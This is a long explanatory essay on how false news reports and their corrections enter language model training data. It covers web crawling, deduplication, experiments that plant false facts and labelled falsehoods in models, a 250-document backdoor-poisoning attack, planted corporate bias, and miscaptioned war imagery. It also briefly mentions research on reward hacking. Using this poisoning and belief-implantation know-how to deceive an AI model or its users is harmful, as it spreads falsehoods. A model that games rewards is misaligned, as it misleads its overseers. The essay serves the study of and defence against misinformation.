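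Later crawls could capture both the false report and its correction, but the false report goes online first, so more crawls can capture it. Suppose each crawl has a 20% chance of capturing any given page, and that before a model's cutoff, the false report is online for three crawls and the correction for one. The chance of capturing the false report at least once is $1 - 0.8^3$, or 49%, compared with 20% for the correction. The model's developer would get only the false report 39% of the time and only the correction 10% of the time.

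Real crawls aren't random draws. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, who work at the Common Crawl Foundation, model the web as a stable core of domains that every crawl visits and a changing remainder. The expected share of one crawl's domains that reappear $t$ crawls later is

$$\kappa + (1-\kappa)\,c\,\alpha^t,$$

where $\kappa$ is the core's share of all domains, $c$ is the chance that a crawl reaches a domain outside the core, and $\alpha$ is the chance that such a domain remains from one crawl to the next. They estimate that $\kappa$ is about 0.4.

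The core consists of sites that many others link to, so a correction in a major newspaper is probably more likely to be crawled than one on a small local site, if the newspaper allows the crawler. But the model describes domains, and a crawler can visit a newspaper's site without fetching the page with the correction. Paris and colleagues point out that no filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched.

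Editors often correct a story by changing the original page, so a crawler must return to that address to collect the correction. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that about 0.7 billion of the crawl's 2.14 billion pages were at addresses new to the archive, so earlier crawls had visited the addresses of roughly two-thirds. But Common Crawl visits popular pages more often, and it may visit an obscure report about Port Maren only once.

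Common Crawl's separate news archive may hold the first version of an article without the correction an editor added later, because most articles are captured soon after they appear. *Infini-News* (Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev, 2026) processed 1.36 billion of the archive's articles and found that the crawler captured most of them in the month of publication.

If the crawls contain both the false and the corrected version of a page, the developer's method of removing duplicates affects which one the model is trained on. Keeping the latest copy, as Olmo's developers did, favors the corrected version. So does the method in *RedPajama* (2024), whose developers worked backward from the newest crawl. FineWeb's method can leave both versions in the data. A developer who kept the first copy found would keep the false version whenever the software read the older crawl first.

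Removing duplicates can also accidentally make a model's knowledge older. *Dated Data* examines the Pile, a training dataset that contained three copies of a March 2020 version of Wikipedia. After its developers removed the extra copies, models trained on it matched earlier versions of the articles better, because older copies from web crawls remained in the dataset. No method of removing duplicates helps if thirty sites copy the Port Maren story and only one corrects it.

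Tests suggest that models can learn outdated versions of a text better than newer ones. *Dated Data* compared monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages to find which month's text each model predicted best. The RedPajama model was trained on a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia but best predicted the versions from mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in its training data dated from before 2023.

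The same researchers got a different result with New York Times articles. In the three older models they tested, knowledge of the newspaper ended near the stated cutoff. This suggests that new articles reach a model on schedule, while changes to an existing page can be outweighed by old copies of it. A correction published as a new article may therefore be more likely to reach a model than an edit to the original story, although nobody seems to have tested this with real corrections.

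A model can also know less about the last few months before its stated cutoff than the date suggests. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) applied the Wikipedia test to Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller relative of the model in DFRLab's audit. The 8B model's stated cutoff is December 2023, but it best matched Wikipedia from May 2019.

They also developed a test that gives a base model the words "In 2022 there" and checks whether it continues with a past-tense verb such as "was" or a present or future one such as "is" or "will". Across 13 models, the year in which the past tense stopped being more likely was, on average, within about ten months of the stated cutoff. A version that also names the month gave April 2023 for Llama 3.1 8B. If the larger Llama is similar, it may have seen relatively little text from late 2023, which would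 be another reason not to conclude much from its failure to recite Reliable Russian News.

### What the laboratories don't disclose

PPC Land lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon among the companies that have used Common Crawl, but this doesn't show which pages each company kept. The companies' own crawlers may also work differently from Common Crawl's. A crawler that runs JavaScript would capture the Glassbridge articles that Common Crawl missed, and one that revisits news sites every day would catch more corrections.

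Outsiders also don't know whether the leading labs block the Pravda sites, which copy of a changed page they keep, or how often they repeat a document in training. Graf and colleagues warn that their estimate rests on one public set of filters and that other developers' results may differ. DFRLab expects the risk to be greatest for open-model developers and smaller companies, which rely more on public crawls and may filter them less carefully. That is plausible, but the audit tested only one model, from one of the largest companies.

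An AI lab could answer much of this without publishing its training data. It could search the data for pages from a public list of known propaganda sites, then report how many remained after each filter and when they were captured. It could also take a sample of news stories that turned out to be false and count how many copies of the original reports and how many corrections reached the final training set.

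## What a model retains after training on false reports

To find out what a model learns from false reports and corrections, researchers train a model on false text they choose and compare it with a model trained on something else. Even a full count of the false reports and corrections in a training set wouldn't show what the model learned from them.

### The bushfire experiment

The closest experiment to real false news is the one on Australian bushfire posts, which Tian and Rizoiu describe in *Misinformation Without Triggers*. They took Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model with 1.5 billion weights, and continued its pretraining on three versions of the same text. One version contained the Facebook posts about more than 180 arson arrests. In another, the researchers had corrected the posts to match the police figures (24 people charged, 183 facing legal action of any kind). The last had neutral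 text in place of the posts. (The paper's main text names a newer model, Qwen3.5, but its appendix gives Qwen2.5-1.5B.)

Each training run covered 256,000 tokens. In the false version, 100 passages from the posts made up 4,500 of those tokens (1.76%). All three versions also included true passages about the 183 people, so a model could learn that number without training on a false post. The researchers trained three copies of the model on each version and gave each copy 12 requests for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires.

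The copies trained on false posts asserted that people had been arrested for arson in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for corrected posts and 1 of 36 for neutral text. Requests for a public briefing produced the claim most often, in 7 of 9 answers. The three copies trained on false posts made the claim in 2, 5 and 8 of 12 answers, so the overall rate is only a rough estimate. In one extra run with 25 false passages, the model made the claim in 6 of 12 answers. A single run can't establish how the effect depends on the number of false passages, but it suggests that 100 may be more than enough to produce the effect in a model this small.

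Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the number 183. The others included 13, 18 and 133, so an audit that searched for "183" would have missed more than half of the false answers. Half of the answers from copies trained on the corrected posts also got a detail wrong, the number of people charged, often giving 14 instead of 24.

To find out which part of the posts led the model to learn the false story, Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages that varied the number and the wording separately. They trained three copies of the model on each combination and asked each copy four questions.

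| Number in the passages | Wording in the passages | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Charged over alleged deliberate fires | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 24 | Arrested for arson | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 183 | Charged over alleged deliberate fires | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 183 | Arrested for arson | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

Models trained on the false wording learned the false story whichever number came with it. One that was trained on the correct number still wrote that "24 people" had been "arrested for arson".

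The researchers compare this to human memory, which keeps the gist of a story longer than its exact details. A simpler explanation is that another figure competed with the number in the posts. Models trained on neutral text also tended to answer 133 when asked how many people police had charged, so something other than the posts was leading them to that figure. Nothing in the neutral text seems to have competed with the phrase "arrested for arson" in the same way.

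The copies trained on false posts also gave the exact false number less often as training continued. A quarter of the way through, they said 183 in 22 of 48 replies about the number charged, but by the end they did so in only three. Most of the replies that had said 183 now said 133, which is still far above 24. The researchers then applied a decision rule that depended on whether the number exceeded 50 or 100. The number of wrong decisions rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96 even as the exact false number became less common. It also rose with neutral text, from 55 to 68, so the posts weren't responsible for all of these errors.

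### A false capital in a guessing game

Part of believing a claim is using it in related reasoning, and a model may state a falsehood without doing this. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with capital cities. They trained eight models, with between 0.5 and 48 billion weights, on 1,000 false sentences per country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They trained comparison models on true sentences in place of the false ones. In direct comparisons of the two capitals, the models trained on false sentences gave the false one a higher probability in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

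The researchers then used the models' answers to play a guessing game. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one, and each city has a seven-digit code of ones and zeros. For each position in the code, software asks the model whether the capital is among the four cities that have a one there. The software then picks the city whose code best matches the seven answers. Any two codes differ in four places, so a single wrong answer can't change the pick.

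The software picked the false capital in only 2.7% to 21.3% of games, 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the comparison models. So a model that almost always preferred Berlin in a direct test usually didn't show that preference in the game. The game's difficulty probably explains part of this gap, since the smallest model found the right capital in just 56.5% of games even after training on only true sentences.

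Training on false reports also caused errors with no obvious connection to the false capital. The accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 88.1% to 61.7%, and in most of the new mistakes it picked a third city. A mix of answers, some consistent with Paris and some with Berlin, can match a third city's code.

The order in which the model wrote things down could also affect whether a false fact reached its answer. When the researchers asked one model for only the currency used in Chile's capital, it correctly named the Chilean peso, but when it had to name the capital first, it wrote "Berlin" and then "Euro". Across 231 such questions to three copies of the model, the model gave the false city's currency or continent 63 times when it named the capital first and once when it answered directly. An assistant that writes out background facts before its conclusion might therefore use a falsehood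 that a short answer would leave out.

### What retraining on the truth repaired

Tian and Rizoiu first tried to undo the damage by continuing to train the model on geography text that didn't mention the affected countries. The number of answers that began with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. If the same is true of news, a false story won't disappear from a model just because later training data omits it.

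Their other method was to train on true sentences about the same countries. This restored the direct answers almost completely, but the effect on the game depended on how the researchers had first added the false sentences to the training text. In one study, they had added them alongside 465 true sentences per country, and accuracy in the game fell from 88.8% to 82.7% after retraining.

In the other study, false sentences had entirely replaced the true ones. After retraining, the models preferred the correct capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but their accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly worse than picking a card at random. Models that had never read the false sentences scored 88.4% after the same retraining. The models that had read them now gave almost random yes-or-no answers rather than still favoring the false capital, which they chose on only 25 of 825 boards.

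That collapse is hard to interpret. It occurred in three runs of one small model, and in larger models the same retraining also damaged copies trained only on true sentences, so the researchers couldn't isolate the effect of the false ones. Even so, a developer who corrects a false fact should test more than the direct answer. The correction seems to last, at least for direct answers. After correction, single copies of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B were trained on another 512,000 tokens of unrelated text, and neither gave the false capital on any of 48 test questions.

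### Forty thousand documents for one false fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used much more false text and tested belief more thoroughly. They studied 24 false facts in four classes. For each fact, they had a language model write 40,000 documents, including news articles, research papers and textbook passages, all consistent with one detailed false account. They mixed these documents, about 20 million tokens in total, with 40,000 ordinary web pages and used the mixture to train Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned.

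| Class of fact | Example | What the model had already learned |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of what really happened |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Related facts that make it doubtful |
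| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | A great deal that contradicts it |

The researchers tested whether a model used a false fact in tasks that didn't ask about it directly. For example, they trained one model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, then asked it to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models generally used the false fact in such tasks unless it was egregious.

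The models also mostly kept their false beliefs when challenged, except for the least plausible ones. The researchers told each model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also had Claude argue against the false claim for four turns, pointing out contradictions, and some models tried to persuade Claude with details from the invented documents. Longer reasoning made little difference for another model, Qwen3-32B, which changed its position partway through in 10% of cases or fewer.

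The results for events after the cutoff matter most for news but are the hardest to interpret. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and wrote false accounts in which they hadn't happened. The original model already found many of these accounts plausible, so a high score after training doesn't prove that the documents caused it. A false report of a dramatic event, such as the missile strike on the Port Maren hospital, makes the opposite kind of claim, that something happened.

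A separate test of the models' internal activity avoids some of this problem. The researchers put 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained a simple classifier to separate true statements from false ones. The classifier caught most of the false facts but missed every false event after the cutoff and three of the five before it. False beliefs about recent events seem likely to be the hardest for developers to find, whatever method they use.

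Slocum and colleagues also varied the training documents. With 500 documents, models rarely adopted the false fact. The change usually came between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, far more than the thirty sites that copied the Port Maren story. But for plausible false facts, a smaller set of documents repeated many times worked about as well as a large one.

The variety of the documents had little effect on the model's answers to direct questions but a large effect on its related reasoning. A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of one text could repeat the false fact, but it was less likely to apply it elsewhere than a model trained on more varied documents. This suggests that removing near-identical copies from a training set removes the reposts that contribute least to a false belief and leaves rewritten versions that contribute more.

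Even training on a very large number of documents doesn't guarantee a change in behavior. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training the same Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task to get a high score) as compatible with good behavior. According to the paper's title, this did not prevent the wider misbehavior that can develop when models learn to cheat. But those documents promoted a way of judging conduct, and a model may absorb a report of an event more easily.

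### Labeling a report as false

Labeling a false report as false may not stop a model from believing it. Developers could add a warning to the top of the page, and many pages that debunk a story already carry one. Slocum and colleagues tested such labels by starting every document with a statement that it was synthetic and that someone had inserted it to make models "believe something false". In another version, a longer note explained which parts were false. The labels weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the rest. Even a note calling each text a fake document from "Makebelievistan" made no difference to the more plausible claims.

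When the researchers asked the models whether the documents were trustworthy, the models answered no and cited the disclaimer. But the training objective rewards a model for predicting every word of a document, and a warning in the first sentence doesn't change the words that follow. A model that has learned to predict 40,000 documents about baking cakes at 450°F has learned to associate cakes with that temperature, even if each document opens with a disclaimer.

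Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found the same problem, which they called "negation neglect" in the title of their paper, *Negation Neglect*. Models trained on documents that flagged a claim as false came to treat the claim as true. One commenter on the forum LessWrong suggested a possible reason, which is that the web is full of pages that call things "fake news", often wrongly, so a model might predict text better if it doesn't treat such labels as reliable.

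Some labels may work better than others. In informal experiments by the LessWrong user gabeorosan, plainly stating that a document was false did very little to reduce belief in it. Belief fell significantly when the label attributed the document to a known fiction author, or when a credible expert denied the claim. According to gabeorosan, these framings may work because they resemble text found in ordinary training data.

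Slocum and colleagues found one method that prevented belief entirely. They trained a model on conversations that opened with instructions to pretend the false facts were true. Once they removed the instructions, the model no longer asserted those facts. Adding the same instructions to ordinary documents reduced belief but didn't eliminate it, so the method can't simply be applied to web pages.

The corrected bushfire posts worked much better than labels, probably because they didn't contain the false claim. They replaced "arrested for arson" with an accurate description of the charges. A useful correction of the Port Maren story would likewise say that the missile hit an empty warehouse. An article that mostly describes the false report and denies it only in the headline might teach a model that the report is true. Real fact-checks usually state what happened and also describe the false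 report, and neither experiment tested them.

### Why 250 documents is not the dose for a false belief

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a language model. The trigger was a phrase that made the model produce gibberish whenever it appeared in a prompt. Without it, the model wrote normally. Each planted document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens.

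The researchers pretrained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The larger models were trained on more text, as they would be in practice. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though those 250 made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Its success depended much more on the number of planted documents than on their share of the data.

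The figure of 250 is not a reliable estimate of how many articles it takes to plant a false belief. Ordinary text contains almost nothing that conflicts with what a model learns about a trigger phrase, whereas a false claim about France conflicts with thousands of true ones. Learning to produce gibberish is also much simpler than learning a consistent account of an event, and Souly and colleagues don't establish how many documents other behaviors would require. They also didn't test whether the trigger would still work after instruction tuning. In a related experiment, where a trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

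Part of the result may still apply to news. If no other page gives a competing account, adding billions of pages about other subjects may not dilute a false claim. Very few pages would mention a hospital strike in Port Maren, so the town's name could work a little like a trigger phrase, with the false report as the only text that follows it. This comparison is a guess, and no one has shown that 250 such reports would be enough for a model to learn the claim.

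### Sudden changes and fading ones

The capital and cake experiments measured models mainly after training had finished. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, followed models during training to see when their answers changed. They continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on text about 52 well-established facts. For instance, some passages correctly said that hockey players hit a puck and others said that they hit a ball. The researchers measured each model's preference as

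$$\Delta = \log p(\text{puck} \mid \text{question}) - \log p(\text{ball} \mid \text{question}),$$

which is positive when the model favors the true answer and negative when it favors the false one.

When 10% of the passages were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50%, they gave it 27% to 33% of the time, and at 90% or more the rate exceeded 55%. (The abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50% to 100%, which doesn't match these results.) With equal numbers of true and false passages, the models still leaned somewhat toward the truth, probably because they had learned these facts in their original pretraining. They would not have this prior knowledge of a new event.

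Models tended to keep the right answer for a long stretch of training and then switch within a few checkpoints. The switch looks sudden partly because the researchers counted changes in the answer, and $\Delta$ can fall for a long time before it crosses zero. In the smallest model in the capital experiment, for example, the margin in favor of the true capital fell from 18.4 to 0.15 for the facts that still passed the direct test, a drop that a developer who looked only at the answers would have missed.

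The training in *Layer of Truth* was also so concentrated that it damaged the models in other ways. Their scores on a test of common sense fell sharply. Late in training, when the researchers asked models to justify a false answer, the models often produced loops and fragments instead of reasons. Some of the wrong answers may therefore reflect this damage more than a changed belief.

Graf and colleagues come closest to the way commercial models are made, because they pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights from scratch and then instruction-tuned them. They planted short questions and answers that favored one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus, and that made up 0.001% to 0.1% of the training tokens. They then tested how often the model chose the favored company in new comparisons. An unbiased model would choose it about half the time.

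In the largest model, the smallest dose of planted text, roughly 520,000 of 52 billion tokens, raised that preference from 52.5% to 63.7%. A dose a hundred times larger raised it only a little further, to 71.5%. A very small share of the data therefore had a clear effect on the base model, although even the smallest dose must have repeated each of the 40 questions and answers hundreds of times.

Instruction tuning on clean data removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. At the highest dose, the smallest model's preference was 18.6 percentage points above a clean model's before tuning and 7.4 points above it afterward. For the largest model, the difference fell from 19.0 points to 2.6. When the planted text had no labels marking the question and the answer, the effect in the largest model disappeared.

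This is good news for developers, but it may not apply to false events. Instruction tuning often teaches an assistant to be balanced when a user asks it to compare two companies, so it could weaken this kind of bias without mentioning Boeing. It rarely includes anything that would change the assistant's account of a missile strike in a small town.

### From small experiments to full pretraining

The experiments differ so much in dose and method that their percentages can't be compared directly.

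| Experiment | Model size (weights) | Training stage | Amount of planted text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Misinformation Without Triggers*, bushfires | 1.5 billion | Continued pretraining | 100 passages, 1.76% of tokens | False claim in 15 of 36 answers |
| *Misinformation Without Triggers*, capitals | 0.5 to 48 billion | Continued pretraining, some models already instruction-tuned | 1,000 sentences per country | False capital preferred in 96–100% of direct tests, picked in 3–21% of games |
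| Slocum and colleagues | Mainly 70 billion | After instruction tuning | 40,000 documents per fact, half of all documents | Plausible false facts survived challenges |
| Churina and colleagues | 0.5 to 7 billion | Continued pretraining | 10–100% of passages | False answers rose from 5–9% to over 55% |
| Graf and colleagues | 65 million to 1.3 billion | Full pretraining, then instruction tuning | 0.001–0.1% of tokens | In the largest model, bias of 11–19 points before tuning and 2–3 after |
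| Souly and colleagues | 0.6 to 13 billion | Full pretraining | 250 documents | Gibberish after a trigger phrase |

Most experiments on false facts add the planted text at the end of training, in high concentration. In a real training set, a false report is spread among trillions of other tokens, and instruction tuning comes afterward. The rates measured after continued training are therefore probably much higher than the same number of false pages would produce in a commercial model. General patterns, such as a model retaining a story but not its details or learning a claim despite a label marking it as false, are more likely to carry over because they follow from a training objective that is the same at every stage.

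The artificial setup may be more realistic for news than for other subjects. Churina and colleagues point out that developers increasingly update existing models by continuing their pretraining on newly collected text. Recent reports then arrive late in training and make up a larger share of the new text than they would of the full corpus.

The effect of model size is unsettled. Slocum and colleagues found that larger models, up to 72 billion weights, believed false facts at least as strongly as smaller ones, while Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of a planted bias. The two results are compatible, because Slocum and colleagues did no further tuning after training on the false documents, and Graf and colleagues saw the difference only after tuning. But neither team tested a large model that had been pretrained on false reports and then instruction-tuned, as every commercial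 assistant has been.

Researchers have started to test earlier stages of training in other areas. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) lists several projects that mixed synthetic documents into pretraining, or into a stage shortly after it, to give models better values. The same setup would work for news if the documents described an invented event.

### Events with few rival accounts

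A model's main protection against a false report is the true accounts in its training set, and recent events have the fewest of these. The capital experiment shows roughly how much they matter. With 465 true sentences per country, 500 false ones made two small models prefer the false capital in about 55% of cases, and 1,000 made them prefer it every time. When the researchers instead spread 999 false sentences across all the countries, neither model gave a false capital in any of its 55 written answers. If a false report is about a town that few journalists have visited, the training set may contain fewer than 465 true sentences to counter it.

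A model is also more likely to adopt a false claim if the claim is plausible. Slocum and colleagues could predict fairly well which false facts a model would adopt from the probability it gave them before training. A report that a missile hit a hospital during a war resembles many true reports, so a model is more likely to adopt it. If every account of the event agrees, the training data also contains no inconsistency that could help the model separate the false report from true ones. Krestnikov found that models mostly stopped favoring true answers over false ones when the errors followed one consistent rule.

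Training on false reports can also make a model less cautious. When Slocum and colleagues asked the original Llama about events after its cutoff, it declined to answer half the time because the events were too recent. After training on the invented documents, which supplied answers, it declined only 20% of the time.

Reliable information supplied when a model answers can still override what it has learned. When Tian and Rizoiu included the correct legal distinctions in their prompts, none of the 12 answers from models trained on false bushfire posts still claimed there had been arson arrests, though three gave the wrong number of people charged. A search could help an assistant answer questions about Port Maren in the same way, if someone had published an accurate account.

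## Whether fake and miscaptioned pictures teach models false events

The experiments on bushfire posts, capital cities and cakes used only text, but false war reports often come with pictures. The Port Maren story might carry a photograph of a burning building in another country, or an AI-generated image. A model could learn the false event from the picture and its caption, or from articles by people who believed them.

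### How models learn from pictures and captions

A vision-language model processes both images and text. Many of these models contain an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers. Developers often train the encoder by contrastive learning. OpenAI popularized this method in 2021 with CLIP, a model it trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web.

The training software takes a batch of pictures with their captions and scores every picture against every caption. It then adjusts the weights so that each picture scores higher with its own caption than with the others. For picture $i$ in a batch of $N$ pairs, the penalty is

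$$-\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the score of picture $i$ with caption $j$. A second penalty does the same for each caption across all the pictures.

During the 2026 war, a much-reused clip of the 2015 warehouse explosion in Tianjin circulated as footage of an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv, according to a fact-check roundup on the news app Newswav. Suppose a still from the clip enters training with that caption. The table gives invented scores for the still and the resulting probabilities in two batches, one of which also contains a picture of an explosion in Beirut.

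| Caption | Score with the Tianjin still | Probability, first batch | Probability, second batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Missile strike on Tel Aviv" (the still's own caption) | 3 | 90.9% | 47.6% |
| "A cat asleep on a sofa" | 0 | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| "Players celebrate a goal" | 0 | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| "Explosion in Beirut" | 3 | not in the batch | 47.6% |

In the first batch the penalty is only 0.09, because any caption about an explosion fits the still better than one about a cat, so the name of the city hardly matters. In the second batch the penalty is 0.74, and the model can reduce it by linking details of the Tianjin skyline to the words "Tel Aviv". CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so a picture of an explosion would often have shared a batch with similar pictures.

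An encoder trained this way can't produce text, so it can't output the claim that a missile hit Tel Aviv. To build an assistant, developers connect the encoder to a language model and train the two to produce text about pictures. The training objective is the same as in text pretraining, except that the picture is part of the input. The false caption now raises the probability that the model will write "Tel Aviv" when given a similar picture.

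Common filters don't catch false captions. LAION-5B, a large public collection of captioned pictures from Common Crawl, was filtered with CLIP to remove pairs whose caption didn't resemble the picture. The caption "Missile strike on Tel Aviv" closely matches a picture of a fireball, so this filter would probably keep the pair even if the picture was taken somewhere else.

Reused pictures may mislead models less than AI-made ones, just as scattered errors mislead them less than copies of one false story. The false captions on the Tianjin clip name several different places, while accurate reports all name Tianjin. An AI-made picture of the Port Maren hospital in ruins has no true caption to counter the false one. This prediction follows from the training objective, but real models may behave differently.

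### Articles about the picture, and captions written by software

A model can also learn a false event from a picture it never processes. If a news site publishes the Tianjin still as proof of a strike on Port Maren, text extraction keeps the article but discards the picture, which could have refuted the claim. Such articles probably matter more than the caption, because one picture can lead to dozens of them and users mostly ask about events in words.

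Third, the developer may replace the caption. Many web captions are file names or advertising copy, so some developers use software to write a new description of each picture, which is called recaptioning. The table shows how this could affect three pictures.

| Picture | Caption on the web | Caption written by software |
|---|---|---|
| Tianjin, 2015 | "Port Maren hospital hit by missile" | "A fireball rises behind buildings at night" |
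| Genuine photograph of the Port Maren warehouse | "Port Maren warehouse after the strike, November 2025" | "A damaged warehouse beside a railway" |
| AI-made picture of a hospital | "Forty dead at Port Maren hospital" | "A ruined hospital with smoke above it" |

Recaptioning removes the false claims, but it also strips the place and date from the genuine photograph, which may be the only picture of what really happened. A developer can give the software the original caption to preserve names, but this also preserves false ones. Graf and colleagues found a similar problem with text, where planted claims remained after rewriting in about two-thirds of documents.

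Captioning software can also introduce false events itself. Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* describes tests with frames from Arma 3, a military video game. In June 2025, Google's AI summary described one frame as showing an Israeli fighter jet releasing flares, "likely during the recent strikes on Iran". Captioning software that made the same mistake would label an image from a game as a scene from a real war.

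### How much fake war imagery there is

There are few figures on AI-made pictures of the June 2025 conflict between Israel and Iran, and some of them include miscaptioned pictures. In its roundup that month, *Fact check*, Full Fact counted at least a dozen widely shared examples of the two kinds combined in a few days.

The best-known AI-made images and videos of the Israel-Iran war showed airports. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes an AI-generated video of a damaged airport that had more than 6.8 million views. Full Fact's *Israel-Iran misinformation is circulating online* traced a picture of wrecked passenger planes in Tel Aviv to a TikTok video from June 15 that appeared to be AI-made. Emmanuelle Saliba of the forensics company Get Real Labs called the conflict the first in which people had used generative AI "at scale", according to the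 fact-checking site PolitiFact.

*How should the information profession respond to generative artificial intelligence (GenAI)?* (Lueg, Nichols and Twidale, 2026) cites reporting that these fakes filled a gap left by a lack of real footage, which is a visual form of data void.

Miscaptioned footage circulated at the same time. PolitiFact found a video on X that supposedly showed Americans protesting the US attack on Iran, but someone had uploaded it on June 14, the day of the "No Kings" protests and about a week before the attack.

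Better counts exist for the war that began when the US and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. The European Digital Media Observatory's *Monthly brief no. 58* (2026) covers 1,690 articles that 34 fact-checking organizations published that March. Of these, 665 were about the war. Across all topics, 338 articles (20%) dealt with content made or altered with AI, equaling the record from January.

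EDMO doesn't count miscaptioned pictures, but its figures show that AI-made content would account for at most 51% of the war articles, if all 338 AI articles were about the war. At least 327 war articles must have been about something else, such as old footage or false written claims. The roundup on Newswav includes an old clip of a port in Yemen burning after an Israeli airstrike in July 2024. The clip got over 180,000 views on Instagram, where it was presented as a US airbase in Saudi Arabia "burnt to ashes".

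AI-made content has become a larger part of fact-checkers' work since then. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), published in October, puts it at nearly a quarter of the charity's checks on all subjects.

A video can be both fake and miscaptioned. Full Fact's *AI mushroom cloud video shared with false claims it shows Ukraine* (2026) describes an AI-made clip that had been online since 2025 before people presented it as a Ukrainian military loss. Full Fact also examined a compilation of supposed Israeli strikes from June 2025, in which three of the four clips were probably AI-made and one was probably real. The earliest copy it found was much sharper than many later ones, which made the mistakes in the AI clips easier to see. A developer who keeps only the latest copy of a video might therefore keep the one that is hardest to identify as fake.

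Some AI war imagery makes no claim about a particular event. Wilkins (2026), in *Facebook Is Letting Accounts Commit Stolen Valor Using AI Slop of Troops*, describes an account that gained over 113,000 followers in about three months. In one of its videos, an invented American soldier asks viewers to remember that he was someone's son. A model trained on this video could learn how soldiers in sentimental videos sound, but very little about the war.

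None of these figures measures what reaches training data. Fact-checkers choose what to check, and several may write about the same clip. A video with millions of views may appear on only a few pages that outside crawlers can read, although Meta and xAI own the platforms where much of this material circulates.

### Mistakes about pictures that need no false training data

A chatbot can also misidentify a picture when someone asks about it. EDMO reports that Grok, xAI's chatbot, said real footage of a devastated school in Minab, Iran, showed an attack in Pakistan or Afghanistan. It also mistook pictures of a 2024 missile strike in Lebanon for a traditional festival in Spain. NPR (2025) reports that in June 2025, ChatGPT and Gemini correctly rejected the caption on one image but then linked the image to the wrong military operation.

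Grok posts its replies publicly on X, so a wrong reply that dismisses real footage, like the one about Minab, could enter a later model's training data. People also dismiss real footage on purpose. In March 2026, many presented real footage of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as AI-generated to support a rumor that he was dead.

### Rock stars and the Armenian prime minister

The Armenian news outlet CivilNet has suggested that fake videos influenced what chatbots say. In March 2026, videos appeared in which Dave Mustaine of Megadeth and Dani Filth of Cradle of Filth seemed to criticize Nikol Pashinyan, Armenia's prime minister. CivilNet showed that someone had made them from genuine footage. *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia* (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026) describes a later test of whether chatbots repeated the story.

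They tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude on seven false narratives about Armenia. For each narrative they wrote a neutral question, a leading question that treated the falsehood as true, and an instruction to argue for the claim, for example as a pro-Russian analyst. They gave each prompt twice in each of three languages, Armenian, Russian and English, which produced 504 answers. Two language models scored the answers before CivilNet's staff reviewed them.

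| Kind of prompt | Answers containing direct propaganda |
|---|---|
| Neutral question | 7.2% |
| Leading question | 4.2% |
| Instruction to argue for the claim | 53.3% |

The last figure measures how often the chatbots followed an instruction, so it is weak evidence of what they have learned as fact. The neutral questions are more useful. They produced 12 wrong answers, 11 of them among the 24 answers about whether internationally renowned artists had criticized Pashinyan. The other six narratives produced one wrong answer in about 144. CivilNet's suggestion that neutral questions are riskier than leading ones therefore rests almost entirely on the question about artists.

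That question is also much broader than the fake videos. Asking whether Mustaine criticized Pashinyan would test whether a chatbot had absorbed the fakes, but when the question is whether any famous artist did so, a single real example is enough for a "yes". One of Claude's answers named Serj Tankian, the singer of System of a Down, as the most telling example. Hovhannisyan and colleagues found no such criticism by Tankian, but Zartonk Media's *Serj Tankian Urges For Snap Elections In Armenia* (2021) quotes him calling the ceasefire deal Pashinyan signed to end the 2020 war with Azerbaijan "horrible". Tankian also said in the interview that neither the army nor the opposition should simply take over, so he was hardly campaigning against the prime minister, but a chatbot could easily summarize his remarks as criticism.

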